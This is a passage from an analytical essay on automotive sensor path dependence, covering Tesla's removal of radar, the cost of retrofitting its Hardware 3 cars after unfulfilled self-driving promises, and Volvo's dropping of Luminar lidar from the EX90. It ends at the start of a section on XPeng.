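Tesla next turned to the radar-equipped cars already on the road. Those testing an early version of FSD had stopped using their radar by then. Cristovao's *Tesla transitioning its first radar vehicles to 'Tesla Vision'* reports that in 2022, software version 2022.20.9 began to switch other cars to cameras alone, without any physical work on them. In the release notes, available on the owners' site Not a Tesla App, Tesla promised "overall enhanced safety" but also limited Autosteer to 85 mph and set the shortest following distance at two car lengths. These owners had previously been able to drive at 90 mph and follow at one car length.

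In 2023 Tesla's technicians began disconnecting the radars in customers' cars. Tesla's service bulletin *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023) covers 2021 and 2022 Model S cars. Technicians disconnect the radar, cap the cable and change the car's record of its radar hardware to "NONE", which takes about 11 minutes. Owners discovered the work as a free item on their service estimates, according to The Drive's *Tesla Quietly Disconnecting Radar in Customer Cars During Service Visits*. Some who objected were able to keep the radar connected, but Tesla's staff warned them that a later update would disable it anyway. One owner heard that the unused radar was draining the battery.

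A carmaker may stop using a sensor that still works once too few of its cars have it. If some of its cars have radar and others don't, it can write separate software for each kind, or one version that uses only the sensors they all have. Suppose a separate radar version costs $30 million a year to train, test and repair, and radar is worth $20 a year to each owner who has it. With two million radar cars, the benefit is $40 million a year and the separate version is worthwhile. When only one million are left, the benefit is $20 million and it isn't, even though each radar is as useful as before. Every new car also sends back camera data and no radar data, so the camera version improves faster.

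Tesla later gave its camera-based Autopark to older cars that still had ultrasonic sensors, and Not Tesla App's *Tesla Brings New Autopark and High Fidelity Park Assist to Vehicles* called it a significant improvement on the old version. Tesla also supported radar and camera-only cars side by side for more than a year. The Drive reports that it left the radar connected in cars with older cameras or computers, presumably because they still relied on it.

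### The reasons for removing sensors

Musk's public reason was that the sensors contradicted each other. *Tesla All In for Computer Vision* quotes him asking in April 2021, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He chose vision because he considered it much more precise.

But a less precise sensor can still improve an estimate. If two sensors make unrelated errors of typical size a and b, the best combination of their readings has a typical error of 1/√(1/a² + 1/b²). If the cameras are typically off by 2 metres, adding a radar that is off by 3 metres reduces the error to about 1.7 metres, while one that is off by 10 metres reduces it only to 1.96. So the argument depends on how large the radar's errors are. Ordinary car radar measures distance well, but it is poor at direction and can mistake a bridge over the road for an obstacle on it. Averaging doesn't help with that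 mistake, because the software has to decide whether to brake.

Musk seems to have objected mainly to Tesla's existing radar. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* reports that in 2021 the radar's quality frustrated him most, and that he believed a high-resolution unit would improve Tesla's system. That fits his 2018 call for "increasingly sophisticated radar".

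Chip supply may also have influenced the decision. Popular Science gives chip shortages or cost-cutting as reasons for dropping radar, alongside Musk's confidence in cameras. A shortage would help explain why Tesla removed the radar before its camera software could match all the old features.

Karpathy gave a broader explanation in October 2022, three months after leaving Tesla, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that Tesla North's *Tesla’s Former Autopilot Chief Gives Rare Interview* (2022) describes. He considered a sensor a liability for the product as a whole because it burdens the entire organisation. Brad Ideas' *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors* summarises his argument that extra sensors make the software harder to write, the data more expensive to handle and the supply chain riskier. Torque News lists a further burden, the need for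 teams to write firmware, the low-level software that runs each sensor.

He is right that a sensor costs more than the price of the part, but the engineers' salaries are a small expense for a big carmaker. Fifty engineers at $300,000 each cost $15 million a year, or $15 a car for a company that builds a million cars a year. The extra complexity is a bigger concern because it can slow down everyone who works on the driving software. But the expense and complexity only set the minimum benefit a sensor has to provide. Waymo takes on both for three types of sensor, with only about 4,000 cars to spread the expense over, and considers the sensors worth it.

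### The engineers who objected

Some Tesla engineers were "aghast" at the decision to remove radar and asked a trusted former executive how to talk Musk out of it, according to a 2023 Washington Post investigation, which InsideEVs summarises. They worried that raindrops or bright sunlight could blind the cameras and cause accidents, but Musk overruled them. The Post's sources, many of them anonymous former employees, said that crashes and near misses increased after Tesla began disabling radar in existing cars.

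Phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason, is a related problem. CarExpert's *Poor culture at Tesla led to unsafe technology* reports that NHTSA received 107 complaints about it in three months, after 34 in the previous 22 months. The rate rose from about 1.5 a month to 36, which is too much to be explained by growth in the number of Teslas. Publicity could account for some of the rise, because people complain more once they know that others have the same problem. The totals also don't show how many of the cars lacked radar. A better test of the effect of removing radar would compare complaints about Model 3s built just before and just after 27 April 2021, since those cars were otherwise nearly identical.

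NHTSA's investigation of crashes in poor visibility gives the engineers' worry about sunlight some support.

### A new radar, and lidar on test cars

In 2023 Tesla was again fitting radar to some cars. InsideEVs reports that new cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer had a high-resolution radar, and ArenaEV identifies the cars as the Model S and Model X. It is unclear whether Tesla's driving software has ever used the radar. Either way, Tesla was still able to put radar into a production car after dropping it.

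Tesla's use of lidar is better documented. Luminar, a lidar maker, told shareholders that Tesla was its largest lidar customer in the first quarter of 2024. Tesla bought about $2 million worth, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Was Luminar’s Largest Sensor Customer in the First Quarter* (2024). Even at $1,000 apiece, that would be only 2,000 sensors, far too few to equip the more than one million cars Tesla sells each year. Tesla typically puts lidar on test vehicles to check its camera data, according to Teslarati. Engineers can compare the distance the software estimates with the distance the lidar measures. Tesla had earlier said that it regularly tested its technology against other sensors, as quoted in TimesLIVE's *Luminar says Tesla is biggest customer for its lidar sensors* (2024). Musk wrote in response to Luminar's news, "We don't need them even for that anymore."

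These purchases are consistent with Musk's view that a finished car needs no lidar, but they gave Tesla the equipment to find out where its cameras fall short. If lidar were clearly worth adding, Tesla would be more able than most camera-only companies to know it, and would have less excuse for staying with cameras.

### Why adding a sensor is harder than removing one

Tesla could switch off radars across its fleet with a software update, but an update can activate a sensor only if the factory has already installed it. According to Not a Tesla App, Tesla began putting a radar inside the cabin of some cars in 2022 and left it unused until a 2025 update, which let the cars use it to classify people in the front seats. A carmaker that is unsure about a sensor can therefore pay to install it early and decide later whether to use it. Tesla may have included the Hardware 4 radar for this reason.

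Tesla would also start with almost no recordings from a new kind of sensor, and it would take on the organisational burden Karpathy described long before the sensor improved how its cars drive.

The existing fleet can also discourage a company from adding sensors to new cars. *Andrej Karpathy on The Robot Brains podcast* (bitdribble, 2021), a listener's notes on the episode, reports that installing lidar was not feasible for Tesla because it couldn't easily upgrade the hardware on its fleet. The notes are brief and may lose some of what Karpathy meant. If they are accurate, the cars Tesla had already sold limited its choice of sensors, which is path dependence whether or not lidar is useful. The limit applies only if Tesla wants every car to have the same sensors.

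Tesla could almost certainly put radar or lidar into new cars today. It already changes hardware during production runs, and the parts are affordable. The software would take longer, and the older cars would be the main difficulty. NHTSA's visibility investigation alone covers 3.2 million Teslas. If Tesla sold 600,000 lidar cars a year in the United States, they would need more than five years to outnumber those, ignoring scrapped cars. Until then, software written for the sensors every car has would not use the lidar. Tesla would have to maintain a second version, as it did for radar, or let the camera-only cars fall behind. The older cars could still benefit if Tesla used the lidar measurements to train their camera software.

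Tesla could start more cheaply by putting lidar only on its own robotaxis, of which there are about 1,000. But that could strengthen existing owners' claims against the company. The customers' cars that supply most of Tesla's data would still collect no lidar data, so Tesla would have to learn to use lidar from a fleet about a quarter the size of Waymo's.

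## Tesla's Hardware 3 cars and the cost of a retrofit

Tesla could stop using radar in cars it had already sold by updating their software. But Tesla says its Hardware 3 cars need a new computer and new cameras before they can do what the company promised.

In October 2016, Tesla announced that every car it was building had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a level of safety well above a human driver's. Customers could pay for Full Self-Driving (FSD) immediately and wait for the software. Ten years later, FSD still requires a supervising driver in their cars, and Tesla has admitted that cars with Hardware 3 will always need one unless they get new parts. 金融界's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the number of Hardware 3 cars at about four million. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026)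 says they were built from early 2019 to early 2023.

### Why the second upgrade is harder than the first

Tesla had already replaced one inadequate computer. Its 2016 cars used Nvidia chips that turned out to be too weak for the software Tesla was planning. In 2019 Tesla introduced Hardware 3, with a chip of its own design, and installed it free in older cars whose owners had bought FSD. The new computer used the same cameras, so a technician only had to swap the units. Tesla's statement about the hardware had been wrong, but fixing the problem was cheap, and the company kept selling FSD in advance.

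Hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023, is harder to retrofit because the car needs new cameras as well as a new computer. The old cameras have 1.2 megapixels and the new ones 5, according to ZOL中关村在线's *特斯拉HW3车主民间成功升级HW4，官方付费升级路径仍未落地* (2026). Musk hasn't explained why the old cameras can't stay. A likely reason is the domain gap. Tesla trains its Hardware 4 software on the sharper images, so the software would probably drive worse with the old cameras. Tesla could train a version for cars with the new computer and the old cameras, but it would then have to maintain an extra version.

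ZOL中关村在线 also describes an independent team that tried the conversion on a 2022 Model 3 in August 2026. The team replaced the main computer, adapted some of the car's other electronics, and used custom adaptors to connect the original wiring to the new parts. The car then drove normally, and the first of its new cameras was working. The team thought the job was fairly simple and that Tesla could have done it years ago. The experiment shows that the parts can fit, but the report doesn't describe the car running FSD, so it doesn't establish whether a converted car drives itself as well as a new one.

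### Why memory bandwidth matters

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. Before the chip can calculate with a neural network's weights, the numerical settings the network has learned, it has to read them from memory. Musk says bandwidth is the "choke point" for an auto-regressive transformer, a network that produces its output piece by piece, using earlier pieces to compute the next. The chip may have to read nearly all the weights again for every piece.

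If such a network has two billion one-byte weights and takes ten steps to reach a driving decision, the chip must read 20 gigabytes per decision. ZOL中关村在线 gives the bandwidth as 48 gigabytes per second for Hardware 3 and 384 for Hardware 4.

| | Hardware 3 | Hardware 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 48 | 384 |
| Time to read 20 gigabytes | 0.42 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Distance covered meanwhile at 108 km/h | 12.5 metres | 1.6 metres |

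The size of the network and the number of steps are invented, but the eightfold difference would be the same for any network too large to fit in the small, fast memory on the chip. Faster arithmetic would not help, because the chip would just wait longer for data.

Hardware 3 suited the networks that interpreted camera images when Tesla designed it. Those networks put less demand on memory than the ones that later replaced them. They mostly applied the same weights at thousands of places in an image, so the chip did many calculations with each byte it read.

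The exact bandwidths are uncertain. ZOL中关村在线 attributes the figures of 48 and 384 to Tesla's April 2026 earnings call, but Musk gives only a ratio of one to eight in the transcript. 金融界 reports 68 gigabytes per second for each Hardware 3 chip and 224 for Hardware 4, a ratio of about one to three.

Musk offered an explanation for that mismatch at the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026. He said Tesla had intended a threefold difference, but that a component another company designed for the chip's network controller had made it about eightfold. If the 224 figure is right, Hardware 3 runs at about 28 gigabytes per second, some 40 per cent of its advertised speed. Musk did not name the supplier, or say when Tesla found the fault or whether Hardware 3 would have been good enough without it. Even at the intended speed, the car in the example would travel nearly 5 metres between decisions.

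A smaller network needs less bandwidth, so Tesla has made one, FSD v14 Lite, for its Hardware 3 cars. In April, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, called it a "distilled" version of FSD v14, which usually means a small network trained to imitate a large one. He expected it by the end of June and said it would have basically all the features of the full version. It still needs a driver to supervise it.

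Further improvements of this kind would help the old cars, but they would probably still need a new computer. Musk said in December that Tesla's software runs about ten times as efficiently on Hardware 4 as it did in early 2025, according to 东方财富网's *FSD入华、与SpaceX合并进展、机器人量产，马斯克在股东大会回应一切* (2026). If the same improvement carried over to Hardware 3, the old cars could now run roughly what the new ones ran in early 2025. But that software was not good enough to drive customers' cars unsupervised either, and Tesla uses much of each gain to run more capable networks on the newer computer, so the old cars would still be behind.

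### What Tesla has offered since January 2025

Musk first conceded in January 2025 that Hardware 3 was insufficient, as the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla* (2026) recounts. He said then that Tesla would have to upgrade the computers of owners who had bought FSD.

Musk was more definite on the earnings call of 22 April 2026, saying that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD" (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). He said FSD buyers could trade in their cars at a discount for ones with Hardware 4, or Tesla could replace the computer and cameras in their existing cars. He said ordinary service centres would be "extremely slow and inefficient" at this work, so Tesla would set up "micro-factories", in effect small production lines, in big cities. He gave no price for either option and no date for the first micro-factory.

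Musk said on that call that he thought it would make sense over time to convert every Hardware 3 car, not just those of FSD buyers, because the cars could then join Tesla's robotaxi fleet.

Six months later, shareholders asked what had become of the plan. Before each earnings call, they submit questions online and vote for them with their shares. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that in October they asked when owners would find out whether they could upgrade for free. The question ranked fifth, with 557 votes representing 652,900 shares. Tesla answered lower-ranked questions but skipped this one, and nobody mentioned Hardware 3 or a retrofit during the call.

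At the December meeting a shareholder asked whether Hardware 3 owners who had bought FSD could switch to a Hardware 4 car at a discount and transfer FSD to it. Musk said yes, but 东方财富网 notes that he gave no terms. Hale (2026) points out in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners* that, according to Tesla's website, the transfer programme had ended on 31 March. Musk had been reluctant in June 2024, when he told shareholders that offering transfers regularly was tough because Tesla should have some revenue (Teslarati, 2024).

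*Tesla HW3* (Schock, 2026), a German article written with AI tools, concludes that the retrofit is now "practically off the table". Musk does not seem to have said this. In the April transcript he commits Tesla to offering the upgrade, and 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026) reports only that the December meeting brought no clear news of it. The article's inference may still be right, since eight months after the announcement Tesla had published no price, date or location, and Musk was talking about trade-ins instead.

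### What a retrofit would cost

The only available estimate of the cost per car is $3,000 to $5,000, which ZOL中关村在线 attributes to unnamed industry analysts. The estimate is for an official upgrade that owners would pay for, so it may include a profit for Tesla.

The number of cars is harder to estimate because Tesla hasn't said how many Hardware 3 owners bought FSD. It had nearly 1.3 million paying FSD customers in April 2026, but that total includes monthly subscribers and people with newer cars, so it is a rough upper limit for the number of Hardware 3 owners who paid up front. The calculation below uses 600,000 cars as a middle assumption and 300,000 as a low one. It also assumes five hours of labour per car to replace the computer and all the cameras and then test them. The price range presumably already includes that labour.

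| Cars converted | At $3,000 each | At $5,000 each | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 (low assumption) | $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion | 1.5 million hours |
| 600,000 (middle assumption) | $1.8 billion | $3.0 billion | 3 million hours |
| 1.3 million (upper limit for buyers) | $3.9 billion | $6.5 billion | 6.5 million hours |
| 4 million (every Hardware 3 car) | $12 billion | $20 billion | 20 million hours |

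Tesla could afford to convert 600,000 cars. This would cost 7 to 12 per cent of the more than $25 billion it planned to invest in 2026. It would still put some strain on Tesla's cash, since free cash flow was only $1.4 billion in the first quarter and the finance chief expected it to be negative for the rest of the year. Converting all four million cars would cost about half to four fifths of the planned investment.

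A shortage of technicians could delay the work even if Tesla had the money. If each technician spent 1,800 hours a year on conversions, 600,000 cars would take about 830 technicians two years, and four million would take more than 5,500 technicians the same time. Tesla also needs these skilled workers for ordinary repairs, which helps explain Musk's interest in micro-factories. If one micro-factory converted 40 cars a day, 250 days a year, Tesla would need 30 of them to convert 600,000 cars in two years, and 200 to convert the whole Hardware 3 fleet in that time.

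Tesla might recover the cost of some conversions. If an owner who never bought FSD started paying $100 a month for it after the upgrade, Tesla would recover its $3,000 to $5,000 in two and a half to just over four years. That is a long time for a car that may already be seven years old, though robotaxi income could shorten it. Owners who bought FSD outright have the strongest claim to an upgrade, but they would pay nothing more, so Tesla has the least to gain from converting their cars.

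Delaying the retrofit also lowers its cost, because every year some Hardware 3 cars are scrapped and some owners give up waiting and buy a new car. Tesla can benefit from this without deciding against the retrofit, as long as it leaves it unscheduled.

### Trade-ins, refunds and lawsuits

A trade-in discount can cost Tesla much less than a retrofit, and it may even make money. Tesla's gross margin on cars, excluding regulatory credits, was 19.2 per cent in early 2026, so a $45,000 car brings in about $8,600 before overheads. Suppose Tesla gives Hardware 3 owners a $3,000 discount and lets them keep FSD, for which they would otherwise have paid $2,400 over two years. Tesla gains about $5,600 from each owner who would not otherwise have bought another Tesla and loses $5,400 on each owner who would have bought one anyway. The offer therefore makes money if at least about half of those who accept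 it would not have bought a Tesla without it.

A trade-in is the expensive remedy for the owner, who has to buy a whole car to get a new computer and cameras. The new car would not drive itself yet either, since Tesla says unsupervised FSD will reach customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027.

A refund would be simpler than a retrofit, but full refunds would cost Tesla more if the outside estimate is roughly right. 快科技 reports that some owners paid between $8,000 and $15,000 for FSD, although buyers in 2019 paid less. At those prices, refunding 600,000 owners in full would cost $4.8 billion to $9 billion, compared with $1.8 billion to $3 billion for a retrofit. A court might order only a partial refund, because the owners have used supervised FSD for years.

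Owners have filed numerous class actions accusing Musk of misleading them about FSD, according to the Miami Herald, which expects his April statements to help their cases. In August 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco allowed two groups of California FSD buyers to sue Tesla collectively. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) reports a risk of further lawsuits after Musk's account of the chip fault.

That account could help either side, depending on when Tesla discovered the fault, which Musk has not said. If Tesla discovered it only recently, it can argue that it sold Hardware 3 in good faith and that another company's component was at fault. If its engineers measured the bandwidth in 2019, which would have been a normal part of testing a new chip, the owners can ask why Tesla was still selling FSD for these cars in 2023 and later.

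The lawsuits could also settle who is entitled to a remedy. FSD buyers have the stronger claim because they paid separately for a capability they never received. Hardware 3 owners who didn't buy FSD might argue that they didn't get what Tesla advertised either, since its 2016 statement was about the hardware in every car. If that argument succeeded, Tesla's bill could move from the second row of the cost table to the last.

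### A computer problem more than a lidar problem

Hardware 3 is a clear case of lock-in, but it is weak evidence about whether Tesla should have chosen lidar. Musk named the computer as the bottleneck. The conversion also includes new cameras, but they are better cameras, not a different kind of sensor. A carmaker that had used lidar with the same chip and made the same promise would probably face a similar bill. Volvo, which did use lidar, has also had to replace computers in cars it had already sold.

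Tesla's robotaxis are further evidence that something other than the lack of lidar holds Hardware 3 back. They use only cameras, with newer computers, and 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that by December 2026 they had driven 10 million driverless miles, in which Tesla says they injured nobody. Waymo may still be right that relying on cameras limits how safe these cars can become. But Tesla is willing to run camera-only cars without a driver only if they have newer hardware than Hardware 3.

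Tesla's obligation to Hardware 3 owners is also no reason to keep the present sensors in new cars, since Tesla has that obligation whichever sensors it uses. Tesla had no trouble moving its new cars to Hardware 4 in 2023, well before it admitted that the older ones fell short. Only the cars it had already sold are locked into their old hardware, because replacing it costs too much.

### How a promise turns an old design into a debt

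Car computers routinely go out of date, and the maker usually owes the owners nothing. Hardware 3 became a liability because Tesla had sold a future capability along with it. At $8,000 each, 600,000 buyers would have paid Tesla $4.8 billion for something it had yet to deliver. Tesla had promised them the software without knowing what hardware it would need.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish unlucky choices from avoidable ones. Hardware 3 may have been a sensible design, since nobody in 2019 could be sure which kind of network would drive cars in 2026. Tesla could more easily have avoided its unconditional promise. It could have sold FSD as driver assistance that might improve, or promised a free computer and cameras if the first ones proved inadequate and set money aside for them. Either option would have made FSD harder to sell or less profitable.

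The same thing could happen with Hardware 4. On the call in which he gave up on Hardware 3, Musk also described the cars Tesla was then selling as "all autonomy-ready". In December a Cybertruck owner asked about upgrades, and Musk discussed possible routes from Hardware 4 to the next three generations of computer. 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026) reports that he gave no conversion plan, price or timetable. He believes Hardware 4 can eventually drive at least ten times more safely than a human. If he is right, Tesla will owe retrofits only to Hardware 3 owners.

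If he is wrong and the missing part turns out to be lidar, the promise would bear directly on the choice of sensors. Tesla built its ten-millionth car in the third quarter of 2026. Excluding the four million Hardware 3 cars and roughly half a million from before 2019, that leaves more than five million newer ones. Retrofitting those cars with lidar at $5,000 each would cost more than $25 billion, and the price per car might well be higher, since the bodies have no place for the sensor. Tesla wouldn't necessarily have to pay for all of it. But if it put lidar in new cars and said that driverless operation required it, millions of owners would have a new argument against the company, which would make this a cost of switching sensors, unlike the Hardware 3 debt.

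Tesla has been reducing that exposure by changing how it sells FSD. A subscriber pays for the current month's software and can cancel, so she has a much weaker claim to hardware that might arrive in five years. By April 2026 Tesla had stopped selling FSD outright in some markets, and most of the growth in paying customers came from subscriptions. In the third quarter, more than 75 per cent of its new-car customers in North America subscribed. If this continues, each new car will add less to what Tesla might owe, and the company will be freer to change its sensors than it was when customers paid in advance.

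## Volvo makes lidar standard and then drops it

Volvo put a lidar on the roof of the EX90, a large electric SUV, before it had any software to use the sensor, whereas Tesla sold driving software before it knew what hardware the software would need. Volvo stopped fitting the lidar in November 2025 and had given up on the software too by July 2026.

### Why Volvo fitted a sensor it could not yet use

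In March 2020, Volvo agreed to buy lidars from the American company Luminar, arguing mainly that they would improve safety. CarExpert's *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes* recalls a claim that lidar could cut serious crashes by up to 20 per cent. This was a forecast, since no customer's car had used lidar to avoid a crash. *Volvo terminates Luminar lidar deal* reports that Volvo likened the sensor to seatbelts and airbags, which helps explain why it made lidar standard instead of offering it as an extra. Volvo also wanted lidar for automated driving, according to *Volvo's New Sensor Sweet* (2023).

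The sensor, called Iris, sits on top of the car "like a visor", as Lidar News' *Luminar Lidar Sensors to Equip Volvo’s EX90 EVs* puts it. The high position gives it a clear view over traffic, but the roof has to be designed around it. Volvo has ruled out adding lidar to cars built without it because the system is too complex, according to 32cars.ru's *Volvo ES90 and EX90 will ship without lidar in 2026*.

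This is the best argument for fitting a sensor early, since no later software could have helped cars built without it. The early cars could also record lidar data for the engineers, and AutoTechInsight's *Volvo pays US$1,900 to Norwegian EX90, ES90 owners over lidar drop* confirms that delivered cars collected it.

### What early owners received

The EX90 arrived late. Lidar News reports that Volvo blamed "software testing and development" and that Luminar said the delay had nothing to do with its sensors. When customers got their cars, no driver-assistance function used the lidar, according to InsideEVs. The cars had so many other software problems that Volvo had to move people onto fixing them, which left fewer to work on automated driving.

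The central computer also needed replacing. In February 2025, Volvo Cars (2025) promised existing EX90 owners a free new one. The original had one Nvidia Orin chip and one older Nvidia Xavier, and the replacement has two Orins. Volvo Cars' *Upgrading your EX90 with a new core computer* says that every EX90 from model year 2025 qualifies and that the work takes about a day in a workshop. The new computer's software can steer the car into and out of parallel parking spaces and fixes faults such as mirrors that failed to fold when the owner locked the car. Volvo's list of improvements doesn't mention lidar. Owners can keep the old computer but will then miss future software updates. The Drive's *Volvo and Polestar are retrofitting EVs with new supercomputer chips for free* reports that Volvo's sister brand Polestar made the same offer for its Polestar 3.

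Volvo hasn't published the cost of replacing the computers. According to Luminar's court papers, Volvo bought fewer than 10,000 lidars, which gives a rough upper limit on the number of cars. At an assumed $3,000 each, new computers for 10,000 cars would cost $30 million. Maintaining separate software for the old computer could easily cost that much within a year or two, so a free replacement may well have been cheaper. Tesla faces a far larger bill because it has four million Hardware 3 cars.

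### From 1.1 million lidars to none

Volvo's orders collapsed in stages. These dates and volumes come mainly from Luminar's bankruptcy filings, as summarised by ElevenFlo and in Bondoro's *Luminar Technologies*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Volvo expects to need 39,500 lidars over the life of the programme |
| March 2021 | Volvo raises the estimate to 673,000 |
| February 2022 | Volvo raises it to 1.1 million |
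| Early 2024 | Volvo cuts the expected yearly volume by about 75 per cent |
| April 2024 | Luminar starts series production of Iris |
| September 2025 | Volvo says lidar will be only an option from April 2026, which cuts the lifetime estimate by about 90 per cent |
| 3 October 2025 | Luminar tells Volvo that it considers this a breach of contract |
| 14 November 2025 | Volvo sends notice ending the contract |
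| 15 December 2025 | Luminar files for bankruptcy |

Volvo's public explanation changed within about a week. It first said lidar would become optional "due to limited supply of the lidar hardware", according to InsideEVs. Then it dropped the sensor entirely. Volvo said in a statement quoted in The Drive's *Volvo has dropped Luminar and lidar for 2026 models* that it wanted to limit its "supply chain risk exposure", and it blamed Luminar's "failure to meet its contractual obligations".

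Luminar said in its securities filings, and later in court, that it built what Volvo asked for and Volvo didn't buy it. At the end of October 2025, Luminar disclosed that Volvo would no longer make lidar standard on the EX90 or its new sedan, the ES90. Manufacturing Dive reports that Luminar also claimed "significant damages" and suspended further commitments to Volvo during the dispute. In court, Luminar said it had shown in 2024 that it could make more than 100,000 lidars.

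Both accounts are self-interested, but the order of events helps in judging them. A shortage of lidars can't easily explain why Volvo cut its forecast by three quarters in early 2024, before Luminar had started series production. By the autumn of 2025, though, the supply risk was real. Luminar had stopped paying some of its suppliers, and Electrek's *Volvo set to ditch LiDAR for 2026 and Luminar is big mad* (2025) notes that Luminar had missed an interest payment. Luminar had also lost a contract with Mercedes-Benz in November 2024 after failing to meet its requirements, so Volvo's complaint about Luminar's performance could be justified.

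Volvo probably helped create the supply risk it was escaping. Luminar needed large volumes to lower its cost per sensor, so each time Volvo, its main customer, cut orders, Luminar became a weaker supplier. Increasing returns can entrench a technology as its sales grow, and here the same effect made lidar less entrenched as orders fell.

### Luminar's bankruptcy

Luminar filed for bankruptcy with about $488 million of loans and bonds outstanding and roughly $25 million in cash and securities. It blamed carmakers' trouble integrating lidar, the loss it made on each sensor, and cheaper Chinese competitors. Polestar also had trouble integrating lidar because its software could not process the lidar data, according to heise's *Lidar manufacturer Luminar loses Volvo as a customer, slides into insolvency*.

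Luminar did not survive. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that advised some of the lenders, reports that Luminar's semiconductor business sold for $110 million and its lidar business for $33 million. MicroVision, another lidar maker, bought the lidar business. Mobility Engineering's *Microvision Aquires Luminar, Plans Relationship Restoration, Multi-industry Push* reports that Luminar had once been worth $11 billion. The court confirmed a liquidation plan on 1 April 2026, and it took effect five days later, according to Weil, Luminar's law firm. A trustee was still settling claims in September (ElevenFlo, 2026).

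The two sales raised $143 million, but Luminar owed about $352 million to secured lenders alone. Those lenders are paid before ordinary creditors and shareholders, so shareholders had almost no chance of getting anything back.

### Who paid for the change

Luminar says it invested about $200 million in the Volvo programme, including $52 million for a factory in Mexico, and expected only about $53 million of revenue in return. That leaves a loss of nearly $150 million, though Luminar was seeking damages and so had a reason to overstate it. The figure is only about 6 per cent of the $2.3 billion Luminar had lost since its founding. The company was already in deep trouble before Volvo's exit brought it down.

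Volvo's own bill for compensating owners looks small by comparison. In July 2026 it confirmed that it had abandoned its planned lidar functions, and Electrek's *Volvo drops lidar for good on EX90 and ES90, pays owner compensation* (2026) lists what it offered in each country:

- Norway: 18,000 kroner, or about $1,900
- Netherlands: €1,500
- Canada: C$2,000
- United States: packages worth about $1,500, such as charging credits or maintenance
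- Sweden: a price cut of 16,000 kronor, about $1,600, on pending orders in November 2025

If Volvo paid the Norwegian amount for 10,000 cars, the total would be $19 million. Volvo also wasted whatever it had spent on lidar software and the roof design, and it owned a stake in Luminar. The new computers don't belong in this total, because Volvo had promised them while it still planned to use lidar.

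Early buyers lost a feature that Volvo had advertised as a safety advance. The Dutch payment equals the €1,500 that 32cars.ru says Volvo took off the price of new cars without lidar, so Volvo seems to have refunded roughly the price of the sensor rather than the value of the safety improvement it had forecast. Buyers' cars did not become less safe, because the lidar had never helped to drive them. In a statement quoted in AutoBuzz's *No more LiDAR sensors for Volvo EX90, ES90, and Polestar 3* (2025), Volvo now says its cars offer a high level of safety "with or without a LiDAR". That is compatible with its old forecast, because a car can be very safe without lidar and safer still with it, but it is a much weaker endorsement of lidar than Volvo's earlier comparison to seatbelts.

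By these figures, Luminar bore most of the measurable cost. That made it easier for Volvo to drop the sensor, because a company deciding whether to switch counts only the costs it expects to pay itself. Keeping the sensor might have looked much more attractive if the contract had required Volvo to pay for 1.1 million lidars whether or not it used them. A successful claim for damages would shift some of Luminar's loss back to Volvo.

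### When it pays to install hardware early

A carmaker that fits a sensor before its software exists is betting that the software will arrive while the car is still in use. Suppose a lidar costs the carmaker $1,000, and working lidar functions would bring in $3,000 a car through higher prices or subscriptions. The carmaker would then make money on average if the software had more than a one-in-three chance of arriving in time.

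Now suppose the carmaker has advertised the functions and will owe each buyer $1,500 if they never appear. If the chance of success is p, the expected profit per car is 3,000p − 1,000 − 1,500(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only if p is above about 56 per cent. The promise makes the same sensor a much worse investment, although it may also help sell the car.

For Volvo's bet to succeed, its engineers had to finish the software, the computer had to be powerful enough to run it, and Luminar had to stay in business long enough to support the sensor. If each of these conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of being met, the bet would have had about a 51 per cent chance of success. A carmaker can improve its odds by delaying choices that are easy to change. Volvo could replace a computer in a day, so it could fix the mistake of choosing one too early, but it had no equally simple way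 to replace a failed lidar supplier.

### How hard it was to get out

Volvo dropped lidar quickly, although Musk said that companies using it would find it very difficult to get out. Volvo told Luminar in September 2025 that lidar would become optional, and 32cars.ru reports that cars built after the 46th week of the year, in mid-November, came without the sensor. The change took about two months, and Volvo had been receiving series-production lidars for only about a year and a half. Another eight months passed before Volvo announced that cars it had already sold would never get the lidar functions.

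To drop lidar, Volvo had to end a contract, build a different roof, cut the price and compensate owners. It did not have to rebuild its driving software, because none of that software had ever used lidar. The EX90 still has five radars, eight exterior cameras and 16 ultrasonic sensors.

In the earlier example with four designs, Volvo matches the company that adds lidar but keeps its camera software, which scores 60. That is not a local maximum, because removing the lidar immediately raises the score to 70. Volvo had paid for the sensor but never reached the score of 90 that would have made it worth keeping. Its cars drove no worse without lidar, so Volvo was never in the trap Musk described. It sold driver assistance and, unlike Waymo, had no driverless service to protect.

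Musk took the July announcement as vindication, writing "I did try to warn them," according to Electrek, which objected that a car with five radars is hardly an endorsement of driving with cameras alone. Volvo's decision shows that a carmaker can sell an assistance product without lidar, as most already did. Whether lidar would have made the EX90 safer remains unknown, because Volvo dropped it before customers could find out.

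Volvo may not be finished with lidar. Luminar disclosed in 2025 that Volvo had postponed from 2027 to 2029 a decision on whether to use lidar in its next generation of cars. MicroVision hopes to restore Luminar's relationships with carmakers. If Volvo returns to lidar, it will need a new contract and the software it never finished, but it may still have the recordings from its customers' cars.

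## XPeng removes lidar and Rivian adds it

Volvo took out a sensor that its driving software had never used. XPeng, a Chinese electric-car maker, went further and removed lidar, which its software did use. Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks and SUVs, is adding lidar. XPeng and Rivian both changed their new models and left the cars they had already sold unchanged.

### XPeng's move to cameras

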